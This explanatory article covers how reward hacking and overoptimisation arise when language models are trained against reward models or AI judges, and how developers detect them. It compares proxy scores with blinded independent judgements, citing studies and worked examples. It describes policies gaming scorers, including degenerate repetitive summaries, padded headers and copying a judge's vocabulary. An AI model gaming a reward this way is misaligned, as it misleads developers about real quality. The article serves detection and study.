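# Detecting reward hacking by checking reward-model scores against independent judgements of quality

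## Reward models and what happens when a policy is trained to please them

In language model training, reward hacking means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Developers train assistants such as chatbots partly by having a second model, called a reward model, grade their answers, then adjusting the assistant to produce more of the answers that get high grades. The reward model makes mistakes, and training tends to favour answers that it overrates. Developers can detect this by getting independent judgements of a sample of answers and checking whether they still agree with the reward model's grades.

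A language model takes a text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. It assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one, so asking the same question twice usually gives two different answers. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks an action in a given situation. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the language-model case is simpler than the classic one, because the prompt is the situation, the whole response counts as one action, and it receives one score at the end. Anyone can therefore treat a policy as a source of responses, draw a few hundred, score them and average the scores.

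### Where the score comes from

A program can check the answer to a sum. No program can check a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which is Lambert's example, but people who could never write down the rule for a good poem can still say which of two they prefer. The standard reward model builds on such choices. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and the model learns to give the chosen response a higher score. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices:

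P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the model. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

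The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five to every score leaves every predicted choice the same. A score of 2.3 therefore means nothing on its own, and comparing it with a human grade of 7 out of 10 requires first putting both on a common scale.

Human choices are also expensive. Lambert puts the cost of one at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for the same choice from an AI model. Hence the AI judge: a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, and use the result directly as the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use the usual formula, in which w is the weight of a criterion and s is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not:

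reward = (sum of w × s) / (sum of w)

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives weight 5 to advising emergency care, 3 to naming the likely cause and 2 to clear language. A clear response that advises emergency care but misses the cause earns 7/10.

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, where answers are not simply right or wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this makes training depend heavily on the grader. Rubrics can also help where a checkable answer exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that combines the two kinds of reward and does better than with either alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses such a combination to train a model to predict what a software environment will return. An AI judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the developers combine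 the result with strict rule-based checks in a ratio of nine to one. They also remove the model's reasoning before judging, so that self-praise in the reasoning cannot raise the score.

The reward depends on the judge as well as the rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed produced a meaningfully different policy. The rubric and judge together form a scorer, which also counts as a reward model because it does the same job in training as one learned from human choices.

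### Two ways to optimise against a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats over many prompts and steps. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the parameters. It draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With either method, the resulting responses are no longer typical of the initial policy.

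KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the initial policy. To calculate it, we draw responses from the new policy, subtract the logarithm of each response's probability under the initial policy from the logarithm of its probability under the new one, and average the differences. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence between identical policies is 0 nats. If the new policy always gives one response that the initial policy gave one time in fifty, the divergence is log 50, or about 3.9 nats.

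Developers commonly build this distance into the training objective as a penalty, so that the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small β allows it to move further away to increase the reward. Under the best policy for this objective, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses this formula to study what training does.

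*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence between a best-of-n policy and its starting policy. This comes to 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further. But a larger KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the scorer overstates quality by more. In a three-response counterexample from the paper, a policy 0.28 nats from the start has its quality overstated by 0.15, while one only 0.013 nats away has it overstated by 0.40, because the smaller change was directly towards the scorer's error.

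### Ground truth, reference judgement, proxy score

In this field, "quality" can refer to three different things. The ground truth is how good a response really is. A reference judgement is an independent assessment of the response by a person, another model or a test, and it plays no part in training. The proxy score is the reward model's score, which the policy is trained to increase.

When a task has no checkable answer, nobody observes the ground truth. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures. The literature's terms can obscure this. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines "true reward" as the hypothetical function that its authors would be happy to optimise, but generally measures it with OpenAI's GPT-5 as judge, while the smaller GPT-5-mini supplies the proxy. Yang and colleagues call their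 stronger judge's score "gold" but say explicitly that it is not ground truth.

The reference judgement can differ from the ground truth, for example when a tired physician prefers a confident answer with the wrong dose in it. The proxy score can also differ from any sensible reference judgement, since a reward model may credit every response that opens with a tidy bulleted summary as "well-organized", whatever the content. A check can only compare the proxy score with the reference judgement, even though people want to know about the ground truth.

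### A score that works until someone optimises it

In Gans's small example, all the layers are visible because he sets the true quality by hand. One prompt has three possible responses. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature unrelated to quality, such as an authoritative tone.

| Response | Probability under the initial policy | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
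|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The poor response has the highest reward by a small margin. Before any optimisation this hardly matters, and the reward model is decent by any ordinary test. It ranks the good response above the fair one, those two make up 98% of the initial policy's output, and the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88. Someone who read twenty responses from that policy would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing the poor one.

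Now train against it. Gans works out quality at the two ends, the initial policy and the limit as β goes to zero. The same formula fills in the rest:

| β | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of poor responses | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (initial policy) | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 4% | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 5% | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 10% | 0.70 |
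| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 23% | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 69% | 2.30 |
| towards 0 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 100% | 3.91 |

At first, optimisation moves probability from the fair response to the good one, and quality rises from 0.743 to about 0.857. Once the fair response has almost disappeared, the reward can rise further only by replacing good responses with poor ones. As β decreases from 0.05, the reward rises by less than 0.03, while quality falls by more than half. Quality also falls under best-of-n, from an average of 0.84 at n = 4 to 0.47 at n = 100.

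Gans chose the numbers to illustrate the point, and real policies can give far more than three responses, but the mechanism does not depend on those numbers. It requires a response that the scorer overrates enough to rank it first, and enough optimisation for the policy to reach that response.

This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example, the correlation of 0.88 held only because the poor response was rare. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the usual explanation for language models, which is that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of response that were scarce in the reward model's training data.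 For those responses, the score depends mostly on superficial features that correlate with quality. Wahi shows that quality can fall even without a shift towards unfamiliar responses. In a calculation with five possible responses, one of his two scorers overrates the response that the initial policy already gives half the time, and quality falls from the start.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

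Reward hacking is raising the proxy score in ways that do not raise real quality, or that lower it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* uses a narrower definition, counting only behaviour that raises the proxy and also lowers the true reward. The wider definition seems more useful for detection because it includes cases like one Wahi reports from a production system. A change to a prompt raised the pass rate on one of an AI judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

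Overoptimisation is a pattern in training where real quality first improves and then declines as the proxy score rises. Gans's table as a whole shows this pattern. Reward hacking is what the policy does to get the score, and the two don't always occur together. The production case above is hacking with no rise and fall in quality. In the table, average quality peaks at β = 0.05, but the share of poor responses has more than doubled by then, so a real improvement in the average is hiding some hacking.

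There seems to be no way, in general, to design a proxy reward that can't be hacked. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two reward functions is constant. The proof shows that exploits exist, not that a given training run will find them, so someone still has to check each run.

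The training curve, which plots average proxy score against training steps, can't distinguish real improvement from reward hacking or overoptimisation, because the score rises in either case. Lambert describes the overoptimised run as one that "looks healthy". Scoring responses to held-out prompts doesn't help either. That is the standard check for overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy has become better at getting high scores on new prompts as well as old, and the same reward model will overrate its responses to both.

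Yang and colleagues saw this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on a separate set of medical questions. The training judge's score on those questions kept rising, reaching 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600. Stopping when the training judge's score levelled off would have been too late, because the stronger judge's score began to fall while the training judge's was still rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same pattern with learned reward models.

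## How the comparison is carried out

A rising training curve doesn't show whether the responses are improving, so the check adds a second curve, made from reference judgements of the same responses. The procedure is much the same whether those judgements come from people, a larger reward model, an AI judge or an answer key:

1. Choose several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy from different points in training, and include the initial policy.
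2. Fix a set of prompts that training never uses, some of them from a different source.
3. Sample responses from every checkpoint at the settings used in deployment.
4. Score the responses with the frozen reward model, and shift the scores so that the initial policy averages zero.
5. Collect reference judgements from judges who know neither the checkpoint nor the score.
6. Compare the two sets of numbers along training.

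### Choosing what to score

The comparison should include the initial policy as well as later checkpoints, because the reward model and the independent judgements may disagree before training starts. Without that baseline, a tester could mistake a disagreement that was already there for an effect of training.

Yang and colleagues graded their policies every 20 steps, and their results show why a check at the end is not enough. In their main medical run, the reference score peaked at 31.2% and then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, so a late check alone would have missed the earlier peak. Checking only the best checkpoint would have missed most of the benefit of their remedy for reward hacking, which leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step. The remedy hardly changed the peak (31.5%) but kept the later average at 30.1%.

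Best-of-n sampling has no training steps, so the tester compares scores at different values of n instead of at different checkpoints. This doesn't require new responses for each n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, drew one large pool of responses per prompt and used it to calculate the expected result for every smaller n. They went up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the initial policy.

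Keeping the test prompts out of training takes some care. For their science runs, Yang and colleagues tested on a benchmark that other researchers had used to build the training set. The main results use only the 368 of its 703 validation prompts that did not appear in training. The trends were the same but slightly weaker on the full set.

Held-out prompts from the training source show how training changed the policy's responses to the kind of request it was trained on. Prompts from elsewhere show whether those changes carry over to other requests. The reward model may be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts even without hacking, which is another reason to have the initial policy answer them too. Every checkpoint should answer the same prompts, because otherwise a policy could appear worse only because its prompts were harder.

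Sampling settings affect which responses appear. A low temperature reduces randomness, which keeps the policy close to its most probable responses and can hide rarer ones. If the product will pick the best of 16 responses, the test should too. The test should also use the product's length limit. If users get a longer limit than the test allows, the judges will partly be grading the effect of the test's cut-off. Late in the science run without the remedy, every response reached the limit.

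### Scoring and judging

Freezing the reward model means using one fixed version to score all checkpoints. If developers updated it during training, or if it is an AI judge whose provider has changed the model, the scores saved during training are not comparable, so the tester has to rescore the responses. Yang and colleagues trained on a changing part of each rubric but always evaluated on the full rubric.

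A learned reward model's scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues subtracted the average score of the initial policy's responses:

recentred score = score − average score under the initial policy

A positive average then means that the reward model scores the policy above its starting point. The scale may need adjusting too. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a one-point lead into a 73% chance of winning, but researchers need to check that prediction on ordinary preference pairs. Gao and colleagues multiplied each reward model's scores by a constant chosen to make its predicted probabilities fit a validation set. They did this after the experiments, so it changed how they interpreted the scores but did not affect the training.

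Rubric scores already run from 0 to 1, and the reference judge can use the same rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both scores use the same prompts, rubrics and weighting, so any difference between them comes from the judges.

Reference judges can either compare responses or grade them. For comparisons, the tester stores one baseline response per prompt, often from the initial policy, and the judge picks the better of the two without knowing which is which. The policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response wins. Win rates fit the Bradley–Terry formula directly, but a policy that already wins 95% of the time has little room to show further improvement. Grades, such as marks from 1 to 7, don't depend on a particular baseline and can show that both responses are bad, but graders can become stricter or more lenient over time. Shuffling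 responses from all the checkpoints into one batch spreads that drift evenly across them.

Judges should not know which checkpoint produced a response, because they may expect later checkpoints to be better, or see its reward-model score, because they may defer to it. For an AI judge, this means leaving both out of the prompt. Blinding is imperfect because a trained policy often has a recognisable style.

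### An example with 200 prompts

Suppose a tester stores one response from the initial policy for each of 200 prompts, then generates responses to the same prompts from an early checkpoint and a late one. The reward model scores all the responses, and raters compare each new response with the stored one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a given checkpoint outscores the stored response by the same number of points on every prompt.

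| Checkpoint | Lead in score | Predicted win rate | Predicted wins | Observed wins | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 65% | 129 | 124 | 62% |
| Late | 2.0 | 88% | 176 | 96 | 48% |

The standard error, which measures how much an observed win rate p would typically vary by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/200). It is 3.4 points for the early checkpoint and 3.5 for the late one. The early win rate is less than one standard error below its prediction, so the scores look about right at that stage. The late win rate is 40 points below its prediction, or more than eleven standard errors.

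A win rate of 48% is too close to 50% to show that the late policy is worse than the initial one. But it is 14 points below the early checkpoint's win rate, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.9 points if the two results are independent. Quality has therefore probably fallen since the early checkpoint, while the reward model's lead has more than tripled. (With only 200 prompts, a fall of five points would be lost in the noise.)

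A wrongly scaled reward model can't explain the fall in win rate, because any positive scale turns a larger lead into a higher predicted win rate. If each point were worth half as much as the formula assumes, for example, the predicted win rates would be 57% and 73%, and the later prediction would still be far too high.

Yang and colleagues look only at the trend, for a similar reason. They don't interpret the size of the gap between their two judges, because one judge may always give higher scores. A fixed bias like this moves a whole curve up or down, but it cannot make the reference score fall while the proxy score rises. In their medical run, the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. A divergence can still have causes other than reward hacking, such as a reference judge whose errors change as the responses change.

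Real leads vary from pair to pair, so the tester should calculate a predicted probability for each pair and then average the probabilities. Suppose the late policy led by four points on half the prompts and tied on the rest. The average lead would still be 2.0, but the predicted probabilities would be 98% and 50%, which average 74%. Putting the average lead into the formula would give 88% and overstate the gap by 14 percentage points.

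Having the initial policy answer the prompts again checks the whole procedure. Its new responses should beat its stored ones about half the time, in both the predictions and the judgements. A win rate clearly above or below 50% suggests a mistake in the sampling or the judging.

### What the statistics can miss

Predicted and observed win rates are easy to understand, but a win rate counts narrow and wide wins equally. A policy could win 60% of its comparisons through slightly better wording and lose the other 40% through dangerous errors.

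The mean gap is the average proxy score minus the average reference score, with both on a common scale. Gao and colleagues interpret it as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward. It reflects the size of the differences, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. With a rubric, the tester can count the errors in each direction separately. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria and the stronger judge 48.7%. The 39-point gap is the 41.5% of criteria that only the training judge accepted minus the 2.5% that only the stronger judge accepted, so nearly all the disagreement was in one direction. Another policy could have 20% of criteria in each group and a mean gap of zero, even though the judges disagreed on 40% of the criteria.

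The mean gap can also miss hacking that is still rare. In Gans's example, at β = 0.05, average quality had risen by more than average reward, even though poor responses were already becoming more common.

To calculate the correlation within a checkpoint, the tester takes several responses to each prompt from one version of the policy and checks whether those with higher scores also get better reference judgements. This shows whether the reward model can still pick out the better of the policy's current responses, which best-of-n sampling requires. It can't show whether the policy has improved, because a correlation stays the same when every score rises by the same amount.

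The correlation between scores and grades can therefore give a different result from the trend in their means. Suppose training teaches a policy to open every response with a confident sentence that raises the response's score by two points and lowers its grade by half a point. The average score rises and average quality falls. But every response shifts by the same amount on each measure, so the order of the responses and the correlation don't change.

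The correlation can also drop alarmingly while the average reward-model score and the average independent judgement rise together. Suppose the quality of the initial policy's responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is then 0.89. If training makes the responses uniformly good, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the reward model's errors haven't changed.

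Calibration by score band shows where the predictions fail. The tester groups pairs by predicted win probability, such as 50–60% or 60–70%, and compares each band with the observed win rate. In the 200-prompt example, all the late pairs fall in the 80–90% band, but the policy won only 48% of them. The highest bands may be nearly empty until the policy learns to reach them, so an early test provides little evidence about them. With 20 pairs in a band, the standard error of the win rate can be as large as 11 percentage points. A band can also mix accurately and inaccurately scored responses, which its average win rate cannot distinguish.

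Someone should also read the highest-scoring responses. Reading a few dozen can uncover an exploit too rare to noticeably change any average, and show what the exploit is. Yang and colleagues found that, late in training, the policy trained without their remedy produced responses consisting largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

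An audit of the top scores will find some overrated responses even when nobody is exploiting anything, because selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which the score is true quality plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions centred on zero:

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

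If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, so the fair comparison is with the highest-scoring responses of the initial policy. Under these assumptions, expected quality still rises with the score, so ordinary noise explains why quality rises more slowly than the score but not why it falls. Because the auditor chose extreme cases, the audit can't show how common an exploit is.

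### Why the responses must come from the optimised policy

The mean gap depends on the policy as well as the reward model. For one prompt, with r for the score and q for true quality on the same scale, it is

gap = sum over responses of (probability of the response under the policy) × (r − q)

Training the policy doesn't change the reward model's errors, r − q, but it changes how often the policy produces responses that the reward model scores wrongly. In Gans, the poor response made up 2% of the initial policy's output and 69% of the output at β = 0.005. A test on the initial policy's responses would have given the error on that response almost no weight.

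The standard test of a reward model uses a fixed set of prompts, each with one better and one worse response. Researchers report the model's accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. The test doesn't include the optimised policy's responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the current policy's own responses, so accuracy on very different ones may mislead. Fixed pairs are still popular because the alternative, training a policy on the reward model, is slow. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this is also expensive and noisy, and that the result depends on the training settings too.

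Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model in turn stood in for the ground truth while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of benchmark pairs, and optimised policies with best-of-n and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then calculated how much of the available improvement each proxy delivered:

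(quality after optimising the proxy − initial quality) / (quality after optimising the stand-in for ground truth − initial quality)

The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The authors call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for 0.75, but reward models with similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality. Overoptimisation also varied at similar levels of accuracy. With one stand-in for ground truth, quality hardly fell as best-of-n optimisation increased, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. Calibration error on a fixed test set barely predicted the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

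Those ten reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, which probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is in practice. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 existing reward models and, like Wen and colleagues, used a separate reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and the improvement after training stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They attribute this partly to accuracy counting every wrongly ranked pair as equally harmful. If the worse response still scores below the policy's current average, training generally won't make it more common, so the error may do no harm. A version of accuracy that ignores such errors usually predicted the improvement better, though still weakly. The errors it ignores depend on the policy, so the same reward model can suit one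 policy and not another.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, avoided that substitution in their main tests by using mathematics problems with known answers. They compared 14 reward models on 16 benchmark designs, then used each model to pick the best of 64 solutions from a policy. The table shows results for five of the reward models with one of the two policies. The first score column gives accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The second comes from a harder design, in which the reward model must rank one correct solution above three wrong ones from various language models.

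| Reward model | RewardBench pairs | One correct against three wrong | Problems solved with best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.7% | 40.2% | 37.8% |
| OpenAssistant | 95.1% | 21.4% | 26.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 94.9% | 55.1% | 46.0% |
| Skywork-o1 PRM | 79.9% | 72.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM | 66.4% | 74.4% | 52.8% |

Across all 14 reward models, the rank correlation with problems solved, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.24 for the RewardBench pairs and 0.94 for the harder design. For the ten that the researchers also used for PPO with this policy, the correlation between RewardBench accuracy and problems solved after PPO is about −0.16. This figure deserves less weight because the PPO-trained policies all solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the problems, so small differences decide their order.

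People wrote RewardBench's correct mathematics solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the wrong ones. The two sets differ greatly in length, so a reward model can tell them apart without following the mathematics. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the correct solutions, the OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 20.2%.

AI judges have the same problem. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two judges whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving on separate tests of general, scientific, coding and instruction-following ability. The other policy's performance collapsed. The judge used to train that policy had more often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as preferring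 a kind reply because it had bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other judge.

These results concern benchmark design, and a better benchmark helps. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that accuracy on its benchmark is much more strongly related to policy quality than accuracy on earlier benchmarks. (It calls the mismatch between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap", which is different from the proxy–reference gap.) But a benchmark can only help someone choose a reward model before training, because it contains no responses from the policy that training will produce.

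Wen and colleagues found that accuracy did not consistently predict the outcome better when they built test pairs from the model they were going to optimise. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. This does not necessarily count against using the policy's own responses, because these came from the model before optimisation, when exploits are still rare. The quality of the responses in each pair mattered more than which model produced them. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a response from near the top of the quality range with one from the middle. They suggest that this is because PPO pushes the policy towards the top of that range, where the reward model's errors then matter most.

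### Overoptimisation is not the only thing to measure

Kim and colleagues judged their benchmark designs partly by how well the designs predicted overoptimisation. To measure overoptimisation, they compared two curves of quality against n, the number of responses to choose from. One curve is for responses selected by the reward model and the other is for responses selected by the reference. The degree of overoptimisation is the area between the curves divided by the area under the reference's curve. Designs that tracked this measure more closely generally predicted PPO results better, but this relationship was weaker among the designs that tracked it most closely.

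The evidence for that reversal is thin, since it rests on 16 designs and a narrow range of PPO results, but the explanation is plausible. The measure depends on the optimisation method and its settings, so a benchmark tuned to match it perfectly may work only for those settings. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using overoptimisation to check a benchmark rather than designing the benchmark around it.

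When checkpoints are compared, too, a small gap is a good sign only if quality has risen. The initial policy has a gap of zero by construction, and a reward model that gave every response the same score would keep the gap at zero because it would never change the policy. Yang and colleagues therefore track the reference score itself as well as the gap and the share of wrongly accepted criteria. They also track the reward on the training prompts, to check that a remedy isn't reducing the gap merely by slowing training. With half of each rubric left out at every step, that reward averaged 97.6% late in the medical run, against 98.0% without the remedy, so slower training did not explain the smaller gap.

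## The case for human raters as the reference

The comparison works the same way whoever supplies the reference judgements, but its result can be no better than those judgements. People are the oldest source. If the aim is text that people judge good, only their judgements can show directly whether a higher score still means better text. A reward model trained on human choices predicts what people would choose. If it gives a high score to a summary that careful readers reject, the prediction was wrong, because there is no answer key for which of two summaries is more useful.

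Automatic measures of quality also depend on human judgements, because researchers usually justify them by showing that they agree with people. That agreement can disappear as the responses change, and detecting the change requires new human judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. For pairs of summaries from a model trained on human-written examples, ROUGE agreed with people's preferences about 57% of the time. For pairs from a model trained on human preferences, agreement was about 50%, which is no better than chance.

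### The summarisation experiment

The same paper describes the experiment that later studies of overoptimisation built on. Researchers at OpenAI wanted a model that could summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Hired raters ("labellers" in the paper) compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained several policies against this reward model, each with a different KL penalty coefficient, β. The policy trained with a β of 0.10 ended 3.8 nats from its starting point, the one with a β of 0.05 ended 19 nats away, and another moved about 250 nats.

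Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written, which gave an observed win rate to check against the reward model's prediction. The labellers' preference for the policy's summaries rose under light optimisation, but under heavier optimisation it fell further and further below the prediction. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

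For a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the 250-nat policy produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent got nearly the same text, including the word "stubbornly", a triple question mark and a closing "pls halp". Each summary still gave the rough gist of its post, but even an untrained reader could see that something had gone wrong.

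Human comparisons also showed that the reward models undervalued brevity. Labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labellers compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit made the summary longer, the rates were almost equal, at 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the reward model. A policy could therefore raise its score by writing more than people wanted, and the trained policies did write longer summaries. Length also accounted for part of people's preference for these summaries, and adjusting for it lowered the larger policy's win rate against the human-written summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%.

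Another test used a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. About two-thirds of the time, the smaller reward model scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added to the end. The larger one usually scored the original higher.

### What made the labels usable

An earlier project by much of the same team had gone wrong because of its labels. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used 60,000 human choices to train a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

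The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is quick to verify. Taking the first three sentences of the source beat the trained model on 55% of the Reddit posts and 60% of the news articles. The researchers concluded that they had wanted the model to learn a different kind of quality from the one the labellers were evaluating.

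A check for reward hacking that used these labellers as the reference could easily have found nothing wrong, because the policy was giving them what they preferred. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose choices trained it. Fresh judgements from those people can show whether the reward model has learned their preferences, but not whether those preferences are the right ones. Keeping the reference judgements out of training therefore isn't enough to make them independent, since the same habits may have shaped both sets of judgements.

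For the later project, Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with labellers:

- The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, discussed their disagreements and then wrote the instructions.
- New labellers went through paid training in which they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed often enough stayed on.
- Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed if they already knew the story.
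- Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and discuss the differences.
- Most batches included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, to reveal whether the labellers' standards were drifting.

In a subset of the comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points) and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The difference is within the margin of error, so labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. In the earlier project, the task was to pick the best of four summaries, so chance agreement was 25%. On Reddit posts, researchers in that project agreed with each other 61% of the time but with labellers only 38% of the time.

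Agreement of 73% sounds low for a reference. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that each judge independently picks it with probability p. Two judges then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 73% when p is about 0.84. Errors of this kind pull win rates towards 50%. If a policy's responses are really better on 70% of prompts, such judges will report 0.84 × 0.70 + 0.16 × 0.30, or about 64%. This makes a rise and fall in quality harder to see, and more labels are needed to find it, but random errors can't turn a policy that wins most comparisons into one that loses most of them.

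The calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently. If they all prefer long summaries, they will agree more often and so appear more accurate. The probability p may also change during training. When labellers compared two summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, they agreed with each other only 60.4% of the time (standard error 5.9 points), against 70.8% for summaries from a model of the same size before reinforcement learning. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed baseline avoids some of this problem, because responses from different sources usually differ more. In the paper's main evaluations, which compared policies with human-written summaries, labellers agreed 73% of the time.

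### What raters reward besides quality

Raters can share a bias even when nobody has trained a policy to exploit it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked several language models for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. One group of crowdworkers graded overall quality and another marked errors, while the researchers carefully checked a subset. Excluding refusals, the table shows how often the second group found a factual error in a response and how often the researchers did.

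| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed errors in every row and, more seriously, ranked the rows in the opposite order. If training had made a policy more assertive and less accurate, these raters would have reported that its accuracy had improved. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased, but an elevenfold difference in the last row is hard to attribute to bias.

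The raters had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p per pair of responses, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so the median rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. Measuring how often the raters agreed would not have revealed a problem. In a similar experiment in the same paper, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the authors describe as good.

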